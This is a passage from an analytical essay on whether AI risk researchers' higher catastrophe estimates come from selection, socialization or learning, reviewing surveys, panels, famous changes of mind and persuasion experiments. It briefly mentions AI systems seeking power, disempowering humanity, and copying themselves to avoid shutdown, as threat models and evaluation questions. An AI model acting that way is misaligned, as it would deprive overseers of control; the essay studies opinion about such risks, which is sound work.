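| The same people asked again years later | Estimates rise at first, then level off | Each person's estimate stays the same, but the average of those remaining rises as unworried people leave | Estimates move towards the group's average, so very high ones fall |

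The learning column assumes that newcomers start too low, since people who start too high could learn a great deal and lower their estimates.

Assigning people to study AI risk is the best way to rule out selection, and some experiments on exposure to the arguments do this. But if estimates rose after an assigned course, that wouldn't prove the arguments were good, because people also tend to judge an event more likely once they have imagined or explained it.

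People who leave the field could be very informative, but it matters when their estimates changed. Suppose a safety researcher goes back to computer vision and says five years later that the chance of catastrophe is 3%. If the researcher already thought so before leaving, that is selection. If the estimate was 15% on leaving and fell during five years among unworried colleagues, that looks more like socialization, although the researcher may also have come across a good objection. Someone who interviews the researcher only once, after the five years, can't tell whether the estimate fell before or after the move.

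### How economists studied their own students

Economists have faced a similar question about their own students, who behaved more selfishly than other students in several experiments. They may have learned this from lectures about people who pursue their own interests, or selfish people may be more likely to choose economics.

In *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?*, Frank, Gilovich and Regan (1993) had Cornell students play the prisoner's dilemma for money. In this game, each of two players earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Economics majors defected about 60% of the time, and other students about 39%. This is a cross-sectional comparison, so it has the same weakness as the comparison between engaged AI researchers and their colleagues.

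They also questioned students in three introductory courses at the start and end of a term. One question was whether they would return a lost envelope containing $100. Two courses were in microeconomics, one taught by a game theorist and the other by a specialist in economic development, and the third was in astronomy. The game theorist's students shifted most towards selfish answers, and the astronomy students shifted least.

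The difference between the two economics classes is the most useful result, because both groups had chosen economics. It suggests that what a teacher emphasises can influence students. But the students may also have chosen their lecturer, and they were only saying what they would do with a hypothetical envelope.

Frey and Meier (2003), in *Are Political Economists Selfish and Indoctrinated?*, studied a real decision that every student at the University of Zurich had to make each semester: whether to give a few francs to two funds, one for students in financial difficulty and one for foreign students. University records showed each student's choices over successive semesters, starting before their first lecture. New economics students were already less likely to give, mainly because of those studying business, and the gap didn't grow during their degrees. Frey and Meier concluded that selection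 explained the gap.

Bauman and Rose (2011), in *Selection or Indoctrination*, did a similar study at the University of Washington, where students could donate small amounts to two campaigning groups when they registered for classes. They matched the donations to records of the economics courses each student had taken. Economics majors gave less often than other students, and taking more economics didn't reduce their giving further. But students in other majors gave less after taking economics courses. So selection explained the economics majors' lower giving, while teaching seemed to affect students who took only a course or two.

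AI risk could work in the same way. People who seek out the subject may hardly change their estimates as they study it, because they were already worried, while people who encounter it in a general course may change theirs a lot. An experiment on ordinary students could then find a real effect of learning that had little to do with why specialists are worried. Researchers who studied only specialists could find no effect and wrongly conclude that the arguments persuade nobody.

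The two donation studies worked because their records covered nearly everyone, started early and tracked each student over time. In an equivalent study of AI risk, researchers would ask all new computer science students to estimate the chance of catastrophe before they had taken any courses, ask them again every year, and check which of them had studied AI safety in between. They would also need to keep in touch with students who dropped out.

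### Four surveys of AI researchers

The repeated surveys of AI researchers are much less suited to the question, but they cover a period in which the subject went from obscure to famous. AI Impacts ran three of them. For the other, *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) asked researchers a nearly identical question in 2019 about the long-run impact of advanced AI. The table shows the probability that researchers gave to an "extremely bad" outcome.

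| Year | Where the researchers had published | Median | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | Two conferences | 5% | 9% |
| 2019 | The same two conferences | 2% | 7% |
| 2022 | The same two conferences | 5% | 14% |
| 2023 | Six conferences and journals | 5% | 9% |

The 2019 figures are hard to compare with the others because most respondents saw a different definition of advanced AI. The new definition required machines to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than a typical paid worker, while the original required them to do every task better and more cheaply than workers. A less capable AI might seem less dangerous. However, Zhang and colleagues compared these respondents with those who saw the original definition, and found no significant difference in how good or bad they expected the overall impact to be.

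The 2022 survey ran from June to August, and the 2023 survey ran in October. In between, OpenAI released ChatGPT, two widely publicised open letters warned about AI, and governments began to discuss regulating it. Many researchers who had never thought about extinction must have read or argued about it that year. Yet the mean estimate fell from 14% to 9%, and the median didn't change.

The fall is very unlikely to be due to chance in who was sampled. Even if the answers had been as spread out as possible given those averages, a drop of five percentage points would be about three standard errors. But the people who answered may not have been comparable. According to Grace and colleagues, only 559 of the 738 participants answered this question in 2022, compared with 2,704 of 2,778 in 2023. If unworried people were more likely to quit the 2022 survey partway through, that year's average would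 be too high.

If all 179 people missing in 2022 had answered 0%, the mean would have been 10.6% instead of 14%, and the share of people giving 10% or more would have been about 36% instead of 48%. That share was 38% in 2023, so dropouts could account for most of the apparent fall, although it is unlikely that all of them would have answered 0%. Even on this extreme assumption, the average didn't rise between 2022 and 2023.

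AI Impacts gives a mean of 9% for both 2016 and 2023, with a higher mean in 2022. The surveys therefore show no clear trend over the seven years, although the last two alone might suggest that researchers were becoming less worried.

The lack of a rise in the average counts against the simplest version of the learning explanation, in which anyone who hears more about AI risk becomes more worried. It also fits poorly with the socialization explanation, because expressing worry about extinction became much more respectable in 2023, when well-known researchers started doing it publicly. If either effect were large and fast, the average should have gone up. The selection explanation doesn't predict a rise, so it is consistent with these figures.

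Defenders of the learning explanation can reply that reading headlines for a year isn't the same as studying the arguments. Many researchers may have seen only caricatures of the arguments, or heard the rebuttals just as often. Some may have become less worried because they thought governments and companies were finally paying attention.

Researchers did change their minds about related questions. The share who thought society should give AI safety research a higher priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 69% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. The median probability of an "extremely good" outcome fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022 and stayed there in 2023. People can therefore become less hopeful about AI and more supportive of safety research without raising their estimate of the worst outcome.

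These averages don't show how individuals' estimates changed. Grace and colleagues found that adding four venues in 2023 made little difference, but new people also publish at the same conferences every year. Suppose 1,000 researchers have an average estimate of 10%. A year later, 900 of them are still publishing and have raised their average to 12%, and 600 newcomers have joined with an average of 5%. The overall average has fallen to 9.2%, even though the average among those who stayed has risen.

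### Asking the same people again

Zhang and colleagues got closer to measuring individual changes. They contacted all 352 people who had taken part in the 2016 survey and could match 49 of them to their earlier answers. They compared these people's old and new forecasts of when advanced AI would arrive, but not their estimates of catastrophe. In all their analyses of the question about good and bad outcomes, they combined the returning researchers with the other respondents.

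Surveying the same people twice can reveal changes that a comparison of full samples would miss. Between 2016 and 2019, the forecast year for a 50% chance of HLMI moved from 2058 to 2060 in the full samples, but from 2062 to 2076 among the 49 people who answered both surveys. The larger change wasn't statistically significant in the main tests, so it may be noise.

The returning researchers were also slightly unrepresentative. Only 14% of those who replied in 2019 had taken their first degree in Asia, compared with 29% of those who didn't reply. In the 2023 survey, researchers educated in Asia gave higher extinction estimates than others. Losing such people from a panel could make its average misleading, so analysts have to compare each person's answer with their own earlier one.

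In 2022, AI Impacts gave returning participants the questions they had answered before, to compare the same people's answers over time. Its summary of that survey doesn't include the results of this comparison. AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024, but in October 2025 it still described the results as "coming soon". Catastrophe estimates from the same people before and after 2023 would be some of the most valuable evidence on this subject, especially alongside their answers about how much they had thought about it.

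The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a newer project, is designed to survey the same group repeatedly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) says the panel may help to distinguish real changes of mind from noise and to identify which experts respond best to new evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes the panel's eighth round, which for the first time repeated a question from its first round in summer 2025. The question was about AI's overall impact on society by 2040. Someone could expect a larger impact without expecting a catastrophe, so the answers can't be used as catastrophe estimates.

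The panel also starts too late to separate the explanations fully, because its experts had already chosen their field, and most had presumably formed opinions about it, before the first survey. The panel could still show whether the estimates of people who work together converge. Taking part may itself change people's views, because someone who has to forecast the effects of AI every few months will think about them more than before.

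The 2022 forecasting tournament also followed individuals, though only for months. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither the specialists nor the superforecasters changed the other group's views much during four months of discussion. The matched answers from the Effective Altruism Survey cover two years, but they concern priorities rather than probability estimates.

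### People who changed their minds

Because there are so few panels, people often point to famous individuals instead. The best known is Geoffrey Hinton, who helped develop the neural networks behind modern AI and left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Hinton told The New York Times that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer thought so. He had also come to believe that digital minds might learn better than brains do, because thousands of copies of a model can share whatever one of them learns.

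Hinton had worked on AI for half a century, but not on AI risk. He became worried because of what the technology could do, and then devoted much more of his time to the danger. That order fits selection better than a gradual education in the safety literature, although he was responding to evidence. Socialization doesn't explain his worry very well, because most of his colleagues had spent their careers thinking such fears were silly.

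Other people's opinions lowered the estimate Hinton gave in public. In 2024, he said that his own estimate of the existential threat was above 50%, but that he usually gave 10% to 20% to take account of others who thought it was lower.

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yann LeCun, has said that he had read about the risk years earlier but didn't take it to heart until ChatGPT changed his view in early 2023. He had expected human-level AI to take decades or even centuries, but now thought it might take only 5 to 20 years. He also said that researchers find it hard to accept that their work could be dangerous because they want to feel good about it. If that is right, people can study an argument for a long time and give it too little weight until something makes it feel urgent.

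Hinton and Bengio are friends and close colleagues who changed their minds within months of each other, so they shouldn't count as two fully independent cases. LeCun had much the same training, knew both of them well and watched the same models improve, but he still considers the risk negligible. He doubts that systems like today's language models can lead to human-level intelligence.

Joe Carlsmith is a better example of someone who studied the arguments first. In his 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith, a philosopher, divided one route to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps. He gave each step a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened:

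0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

Carlsmith's argument had six steps: it becomes possible to build the relevant kind of AI; people have strong incentives to build it; safe versions are much harder to build than attractive unsafe ones; some systems seek power in harmful ways; this leaves humanity permanently disempowered; and this is a catastrophe. In May 2022, Carlsmith added a note saying that the estimate had risen to more than 10%. A doubling like this doesn't have to involve a dramatic change of mind, since raising both of the 40% figures to 57% would be enough.

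In *Predictable Updating about AI Risk* (2023), Carlsmith argued that people who expect to be more worried in future should be more worried already. Someone at 10% who thinks there is a 50% chance that new evidence will raise their estimate to 18% must also think there is a 50% chance that it will lower it to 2%, because the two have to average 10%. A rational person's estimate can rise several times in a row, but they can't expect this in advance. So newcomers who learn that most people's estimates rise as they study should raise their own immediately, unless they think something other than good evidence causes the rise.

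Other people have studied the question for years without becoming very worried. The economist Robin Hanson worked in AI research in the 1980s and early 1990s and debated the risk at length with Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2008, so unfamiliarity with the arguments can't explain his view. Hanson thinks it unlikely that a single AI system will suddenly improve itself and outgrow the rest of the world, because progress usually comes from many small innovations spread across many organisations. He also thinks that much of the fear of AI is really a fear that our descendants will have different values from ours, which he expects to happen with or without AI.

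Nora Belrose, who has led research on the inner workings of AI models at the non-profit EleutherAI, spent years among people who worry about AI but found technical work reassuring. In *AI Is Easy to Control* (2023), she and Quintin Pope put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at about 1%. They argued that developers have far more control over an AI than parents have over a child, because developers can read and change everything inside it and test it as often as they like.

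Counting cases like these to see which side has more would be misleading, because journalists are much more interested in a famous scientist who decides that the technology could kill everyone than in one who moves from 4% to 3%. A person who becomes worried also has a reason to give interviews, sign letters and change jobs, while a person who stops worrying may just work on something else. Hanson and Belrose are unusual because they kept writing about a risk they consider small. The cases also favor famous people, since newspapers don't interview the thousands of ordinary researchers whose estimates are in the surveys.

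People may also be wrong about why they changed their minds. In an experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, shoppers chose which of four identical pairs of stockings was best. They strongly favoured the pair furthest to the right, but said they chose it for its quality, and nobody mentioned its position. Similarly, someone who says an argument was decisive may not notice how much a friend's opinion or a new job influenced them. Statements made at the time are more reliable than memories, which is one reason Carlsmith's dated estimates are useful.

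### AI changed while they were studying it

Hinton's and Bengio's accounts raise a problem for all comparisons over time. Anyone who has studied AI risk for ten years has also watched AI improve during those years, so a rise in their estimate could come from their study or from the progress in AI.

A survey done at one time also can't separate the effect of studying AI risk for longer from the effect of having started earlier. Everyone who has studied it for ten years started ten years ago, when the subject attracted different sorts of people. To vary only the length of study, researchers would have to survey people who started in the same year at several later dates, but AI would also change between surveys.

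Comparing changes in two groups over the same period can help. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | First survey | Five years later | Rise | Odds multiplied by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People who studied AI risk | 10% | 16% | 6 points | 1.7 |
| People who didn't | 4% | 8% | 4 points | 2.1 |

This example doesn't support the idea that study raised estimates, even though the people who studied rose by 6 points and the others by 4. Both groups saw AI improve, and if two people agree about how strong a piece of evidence is, it should multiply their odds by the same amount, not add the same number of points to their estimates. Measured in odds, the people who didn't study changed more. A real comparison would also have to account for people who study AI risk following the news more closely.

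AI hasn't always advanced faster than researchers expected. Researchers surveyed in 2016 gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform professional testers on all Atari games by late 2033, and a DeepMind system beat the human benchmark in 2020. But Zhang and colleagues calculate that the same group expected about four of the survey's milestones to be reached by January 2022, and only two were, a difference that could be due to chance. So a researcher who followed AI until then had seen some striking surprises, but researchers had not generally misjudged the pace of progress.

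Expectations changed much more after that. Between 2022 and 2023, researchers' forecasts moved earlier for 21 of 32 tasks, and the date for a 50% chance of HLMI moved from 2060 to 2047. It is more surprising, then, that their catastrophe estimates didn't rise, since less time until HLMI means less time to make it safe. Part of the explanation is that the question told respondents to assume HLMI would exist, so they had less reason to change their answers when it seemed more likely or closer. Many researchers also don't seem to connect the timing of HLMI with its risks. In the 2019 survey, how good or bad a researcher expected the effects of advanced AI to be didn't significantly predict when they expected it to arrive.

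Watching AI improve can't fully explain high estimates. Researchers with twenty or more years in their field had seen the most progress, yet they were slightly less likely than average to give an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

Some people also have evidence that the public lacks. AI companies test their models for months before releasing them, and keep some for their own use. If employees at one company tested an internal model far more powerful than any public one and found it hard to control, they could become much more worried about AI.

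In that case, these employees would have learned from test results that outsiders hadn't seen, rather than from the arguments in books. An outsider could read about AI risk for years without learning what these employees knew.

But worried employees wouldn't necessarily give high estimates of catastrophe. An employee could think a model too dangerous to release because criminals might use it to break into computers, while still putting the chance of extinction at 1%. Some employees may also have joined the company because they were already worried about AI, and people who discuss frightening test results can influence one another. Selection and socialization could therefore make employees more worried than the results justified. The company's incentives would have the opposite effect, since holding back a model is costly.

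Releasing the model would test whether private evidence is the main reason the employees are more worried. If it is, outside experts should become more worried once they can examine the same model, and the gap between the two groups should shrink. If outsiders examine it thoroughly and the gap stays as wide, the employees' worry probably has more to do with who they are or whom they work with. The test would require recording both groups' estimates before the release.

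## What happens when people are given the arguments

Several researchers have given people some of the arguments about AI risk, through anything from a few headlines to eight weeks of debate, and measured whether their views changed. If people were handed a text, selection can't explain a change in their answers. But the change could still come from the text being one-sided, from answering the same question twice, or from guessing what the researcher hopes to find.

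### Headlines and short readings

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, gave participants the least material and had by far the largest sample. In 2024, they ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants, 9,300 in the United States and the rest in the United Kingdom. One group read five headlines, each with a short introductory text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read headlines about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that only the content would differ between groups.

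The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause such a catastrophe. Compared with the control group, ratings rose by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 points in June. The June experiment also used a ten-point scale, where ratings rose by only 0.31 points. An equally strong effect would have been more than half a point on that scale, and the rise was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

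The headlines probably had a small effect, but nobody can convert it into a catastrophe estimate. The question was how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" a harm, and people can think AI is capable of something it will probably never do. Although the headlines weren't about present harms, in February they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause those harms by 0.18 points. Some of the effect may therefore have been general unease about AI.

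Field gave AI experts longer texts that could still be read in five minutes. In one, the computer scientist Stuart Russell summarised the case that advanced AI could be dangerous. In another, the computer scientist Bill Joy warned mainly about technologies other than AI. The third was a vivid scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The control text was a WIRED article about a way to block malicious uses of AI.

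After reading, the experts agreed slightly less that catastrophic risks are overstated and slightly more that researchers should be concerned about them, but the changes were too small to establish an effect. Responses to Aschenbrenner's scenario and the WIRED article were similar, although the WIRED article doesn't mention existential risk, so the slight trend may have come from answering the questions a second time.

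Field suggests that the experts held settled worldviews and may have been defensive about them, but the experiment was too small to show whether this is true. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text. With groups of that size, the effects of two texts would probably have to differ by around half a point on the five-point scale to be distinguishable from chance, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect like the one Hoes and Gilardi measured. Field also didn't question the experts again later.

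### News items and single arguments

The public should be easier to persuade than experts, because many people have never considered the question. In 2024, Rethink Priorities asked about 1,450 British adults to list the three most likely causes of human extinction in the next 100 years, and estimated from their answers that 9% of the public would mention AI. When the pollster YouGov offered a list of possible causes in 2023, about 17% chose AI. People who think of AI only when a survey mentions it have to make up an estimate on the spot, and have little reason to defend it later.

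These improvised estimates aren't especially low. In an earlier American survey by Rethink Priorities, the most common estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 1%, but the median was about 15%, three times the usual median among AI researchers. The two medians aren't strictly comparable, because the format of the question can change the public's answers enormously. Still, it's hard to argue that people who know little about the subject generally start with estimates near zero and raise them as they learn more.

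The Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to raise public awareness of such risks, tested how news coverage affects these estimates. In April 2023, it showed each of 350 Americans one of seven articles or videos and asked them before and after how likely AI was to cause human extinction within a century. The average estimate rose for all seven items. The largest rise was 11 percentage points, for a Time article in which Eliezer Yudkowsky called for AI development to be shut down. The smallest was about 4 points, for another Time article and for a Fox News article about an AI pioneer who thought it "not inconceivable" that AI could wipe out humanity.

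An earlier round, with 500 American and Dutch participants, had a similar result. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3% after participants saw material such as television reports on Stephen Hawking's warnings and a video by the YouTuber PewDiePie.

But the Observatory had no control group, and one of its results suggests that the arguments didn't cause all of the increase. A Fox News video about the White House's response to concerns about AI raised the average by about 8 points, as much as an article in The Economist on how to stop AI going rogue. Viewers may have inferred from the officials' response that serious people share the worry, which is some evidence for it. They may also have simply guessed which way the researchers expected their answers to move. The median rose much less than the average for the video, so a few people with very large increases may have produced most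 of the change.

AI Impacts came closer to testing the arguments themselves, in four informal polls of about 570 Americans. Participants gave an estimate, read one of eleven short arguments, rated how compelling it was and then gave another estimate. One of the eleven was a decoy, consisting only of the claim that AI might contribute substantially to music production.

In the main poll of 500 people, 65% didn't change their estimate, 20% raised it and 15% lowered it. The real arguments raised estimates by an average of 1.3 percentage points, from a starting average of about 24%. The decoy was among the least effective at raising estimates, which suggests that content made some difference. But participants rated it the third most compelling of the eleven, so people's ratings of an argument seem to be a poor predictor of whether it will change their estimate.

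An appeal to expert opinion did worst. According to the text, experts put the risk at around 5%, while the participants' own median was 11%, so anyone who trusted the experts had a reason to become less worried.

The first of the four polls listed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates while only 7 raised them. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, estimates rose on average. The first poll was small, and its other details may also have mattered, but the reversal is a serious problem for treating these experiments as tests of the learning explanation. If estimates rise after people read a case for worry, that shows the case can persuade them. To show that informed people worry more, an experiment would have to give participants a fair selection of what informed people know, including the counterarguments.

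### An hour of conversation

In February and March 2022, the researcher Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. Gates had found 92 of them through their submissions to two large machine-learning conferences. In each interview, Gates presented arguments for worrying about advanced AI, such as that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended and that this is dangerous. The two then discussed the interviewee's objections.

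Five or six months later, Gates contacted 86 of the researchers again, and 82 replied. Of those who replied, 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. This is one of the few attempts to check whether the effects of hearing the arguments last.

The follow-up didn't measure how far anyone's estimate had moved, or in which direction. A researcher who had learned what AI alignment means, and now thought the field was interesting but misguided, could truthfully report a lasting effect. There was also no comparison group of people who weren't interviewed, and the researchers may have changed their minds for other reasons in those months. Few people responded to the original invitations, which Gates thought had biased the sample towards friendly people. Such people may also be inclined to tell an interviewer that the conversation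 mattered.

At some point in the conversation, 55 of the researchers called the argument about designers' intentions valid, and 30 of those had never heard of AI alignment. Many people, then, accept this part of the case the first time they hear it. Researchers who had heard of alignment were only a bit more likely to accept the argument, which fits the weak relationship found in the surveys. People can also accept the argument without giving a high estimate of catastrophe. A common reply was that developers would fix such problems in the normal course of their work.

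The Harvard event of March 2026 lasted about as long, but the audience had chosen to come. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke for 13 minutes and then talked for about 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist. Kestin raised counterarguments, including that language models may be better able to understand human values because they learn from human writing. The audience then asked questions for 13 minutes.

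In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares report that 89 of the roughly 180 people at the event completed surveys both before and after it. Their average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89, 54 chose the same range both times, 29 chose a higher one, and 6 chose a lower one. The size of the change depended on how familiar people said they had been with the arguments.

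| Familiarity before the event | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The drop in the experts' estimates comes from two people, so it may be due to chance. The other results fit the learning explanation, which predicts that estimates rise at first and then level off.

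Kestin and Soares found no significant correlation before the event between people's familiarity with the arguments and their estimates. Afterwards the correlation was negative, so people who had known less tended to give higher estimates. If hearing the arguments raised estimates permanently, the people who already knew them well should have arrived with higher estimates than the newcomers. Perhaps the rise fades, and the more familiar members of the audience had been through it years before. Or perhaps newcomers who choose to attend an event about human extinction are more worried than other newcomers, which would hide a real difference between people who know the subject and people who don't.

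People at the event also had obvious reasons besides the arguments to raise their estimates. They had just heard a speaker argue that AI is dangerous, and then saw the same questions again. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that the audience may have felt social pressure, and say that anonymous answers would have reduced but not removed it. This pressure might affect newcomers most, since people who have held a view for years already have an answer ready. The study had no later survey to check whether the newcomers kept their new estimates.

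### Months of debate between forecasters

The tests with the public measured changes in estimates that many participants had probably never thought about before. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament instead involved people who make forecasts carefully, and they had from June to October to argue. According to Hadshar, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in various fields deliberated on existential and catastrophic risks in four stages. The organisers gave them incentives to forecast accurately and share persuasive arguments.

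At the end, the AI experts' median of 3% was still about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* reports that neither group had persuaded the other much. The two groups often agreed about what AI would be able to do in the next few years, so better information about near-term progress would not have settled their disagreement.

The blogger Scott Alexander thought estimates hadn't moved because many participants, perhaps including some of the AI experts, had never really encountered the arguments about extinction before. They had a couple of months to absorb them while also working on a dozen other questions, and he doubted that this was enough even for a smart person. If he was right, people who concentrated on AI alone should have changed their estimates more.

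### Eight weeks on one question

In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues brought together 22 people who strongly disagreed about AI risk for an eight-week adversarial collaboration, in which opponents agree to investigate their disagreement together. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts in relevant fields. The 11 concerned participants were all experts in relevant fields, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and by others in effective altruism.

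The participants read background material, wrote forecasts, argued online and met on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The two groups' median estimates of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 hardly came closer together.

| Question | Sceptics | Concerned participants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
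| The same question at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI outperforms humans in over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year by which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The concerned group's estimate had been 250 times the sceptics' estimate and was still about 167 times as high afterwards. Some of that change had little to do with the debate, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed this to the attention that policymakers and the public were paying to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

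The definition of catastrophe was also strict. It covered only extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. A future in which AI held all the power but billions of people lived comfortably would not have counted, although it might count as "permanent and severe disempowerment" in the AI Impacts surveys. A looser definition might have raised the sceptics' tiny estimate.

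The result is hard to attribute to ignorance. Both groups summarised each other's arguments well, during the project and in later surveys, and the sceptics had spent the equivalent of two full working weeks on the subject. Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence against the idea that such disagreements persist because people haven't engaged with the other side or don't understand it. The result is also some of the best available evidence against a strong version of the learning explanation, in which serious study persuades most sceptics.

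The study included only eleven sceptics, and the researchers picked them because they disagreed strongly with the concerned group. They weren't looking for people who put the chance of catastrophe at 3% and could have been persuaded either way. A sceptic who has already resisted the usual arguments may be much harder to persuade than an ordinary AI researcher who has never heard them.

Small changes in belief aren't unique to AI either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scientists who had taken part in such projects whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs. About 34% reported a change, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated, often because both sides had refined their theories without abandoning them. Some of those scientists had run new studies together, whereas participants in the AI project mostly had arguments and forecasts,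 and no experiment that could show within eight weeks who was right about 2100.

### What still divided them

The table shows that the two groups agreed on more than their headline estimates suggest. Both expected very capable AI this century. They also gave similar probabilities to a broad set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population and very low human well-being. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlighted the finding that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe in that period. Some of the agreement must come from the broader question, which counts an AI that made people miserable as well as one that killed them.

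The two groups disagreed most about the speed of change. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, so they thought the sudden extinction of a widespread species was unlikely. The concerned participants started from the history of intelligent species and pointed out that the arrival of humans had often led to the extinction of large mammals. Both patterns are real, and the participants couldn't determine from the arguments which one AI will follow.

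The concerned participants and the sceptics also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be for even an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond to warning signs. The concerned participants were willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, but the sceptics doubted that such arguments are much use for forecasting.

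That last difference could explain why 80 hours had so little effect. Reading more arguments of a kind you distrust won't move you far, even if you can repeat them accurately. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the sceptics would respond more to real demonstrations of dangerous capabilities. One of the most useful questions the project identified was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could do things like copy itself and avoid being shut down. The sceptics would become more worried if this happened, and the concerned group would become less worried if it didn't.

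Even this question, one of the best that Rosenberg and colleagues could find, would resolve little of the disagreement. They calculated that for the middle pair of opponents, whose estimates were 22.7 percentage points apart, learning the answer would on average reduce the gap to about 21.5 points, a reduction of about 5%.

In both groups, one of the questions participants expected to learn most from was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think a likelier reason for this than socialization is that a change of mind among people you trust suggests surprising new information has come out. But people who treat their peers' views as evidence in this way could all be waiting for one another to change their minds first.

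Many sceptics saw themselves as at least somewhat worried. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another argued that the policy response should be the same whether the chance of most of humanity dying is 1% or 25%. So participants could agree that the danger deserved attention even though their estimates stayed far apart.

### Comparing the shifts with the gap

The shifts in these studies can be compared with the gap between the medians of 5% and 9% in the 2023 AI Impacts survey. Odds make a fairer comparison than percentage points because the starting estimates were very different. The calculation is rough, especially where it uses a group's average.

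| Comparison | Lower engagement, or before | Higher engagement, or after | Odds multiplied by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI researchers who had thought little and a lot (medians) | 5% | 9% | 1.9 |
| One article or video, first round of the Observatory's tests (averages) | 13.5% | 20.3% | 1.6 |
| One short argument in the AI Impacts polls (averages) | 24% | 25.3% | 1.1 |
| The Harvard event (averages) | 50.5% | 56.9% | 1.3 |
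| Sceptics after eight weeks (medians) | 0.10% | 0.12% | 1.2 |
| Concerned participants after eight weeks (medians) | 25% | 20% | 0.75 |

At first sight, reading the arguments seems enough to explain the gap among AI researchers. If one news item can multiply a reader's odds by 1.6, two articles with the same effect would raise a researcher's estimate from 5% to above 9%.

If every article had this effect, AI researchers' estimates should have risen sharply in 2023. Three such articles would take the same researcher from 5% to about 18%, and many researchers must have seen a lot more than three that year. Yet the average estimate in the AI Impacts surveys didn't rise between 2022 and 2023. Either news items affect AI researchers much less than they affect the public, or the effects fade, or each new item adds less than the last, or part of the effect was never a change of belief.

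That last possibility is a familiar problem in psychology. People who answer a question, watch a video about the danger of AI and then see the question again can guess which answer the researcher wants. Some will give that answer to please the researcher, and others will raise their number to avoid looking inattentive. This bias is probably strongest in the Observatory's tests and at the Harvard event. Neither had control groups, and the organisers of both included people trying to raise concern about AI. The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi compared separate groups, so the bias is probably weaker there, and the effects they found were small.

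Careless answering also adds noise. In the AI Impacts polls, people who answered with a slider changed their estimates more often in both directions than people who typed a number or pressed a button, most likely because it is hard to put a slider back in the same place. One participant rated an argument four out of five for how compelling it was, then cut their estimate from 26% to zero. Without a control group, researchers can't tell how much of this movement would have happened without the arguments.

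However, a short exposure can have a lasting effect. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes earlier research in which a conversation with an AI, using evidence tailored to the person, lastingly reduced belief in conspiracy theories. The effect may not carry over to arguments about machines that don't exist yet, because these rest on fewer checkable facts. A claim about a past event often depends on such facts, like who was where and when. The only way to find out is to question people again after several months, preferably in a survey that doesn't remind them of the first one.

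### Whether weeks can stand in for years

Defenders of the learning explanation can say that none of these studies resembles what a specialist does. Someone who works on AI risk for five years meets objections, finds that some of their own arguments fail, learns how AI systems behave and returns to the same question many times. An hour with Nate Soares can't reproduce that, and neither can eight weeks of part-time debate, which may be enough time for people to learn an argument but not to change how they see the world.

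This reply helps explain why people who work on AI risk for a living give high estimates. It works less well for the gap between 5% and 9%, because most of the engaged researchers in the AI Impacts survey weren't specialists, and many have probably spent less than 80 hours on the subject. If that much study typically moved people from 5% to 9%, we might expect the sceptics' odds to have nearly doubled too, to about 0.19%, but they reached only 0.12%.

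That comparison isn't decisive, since the sceptics were so few and so unlike ordinary AI researchers. But it weakens the case that the experiments failed only because they were short.

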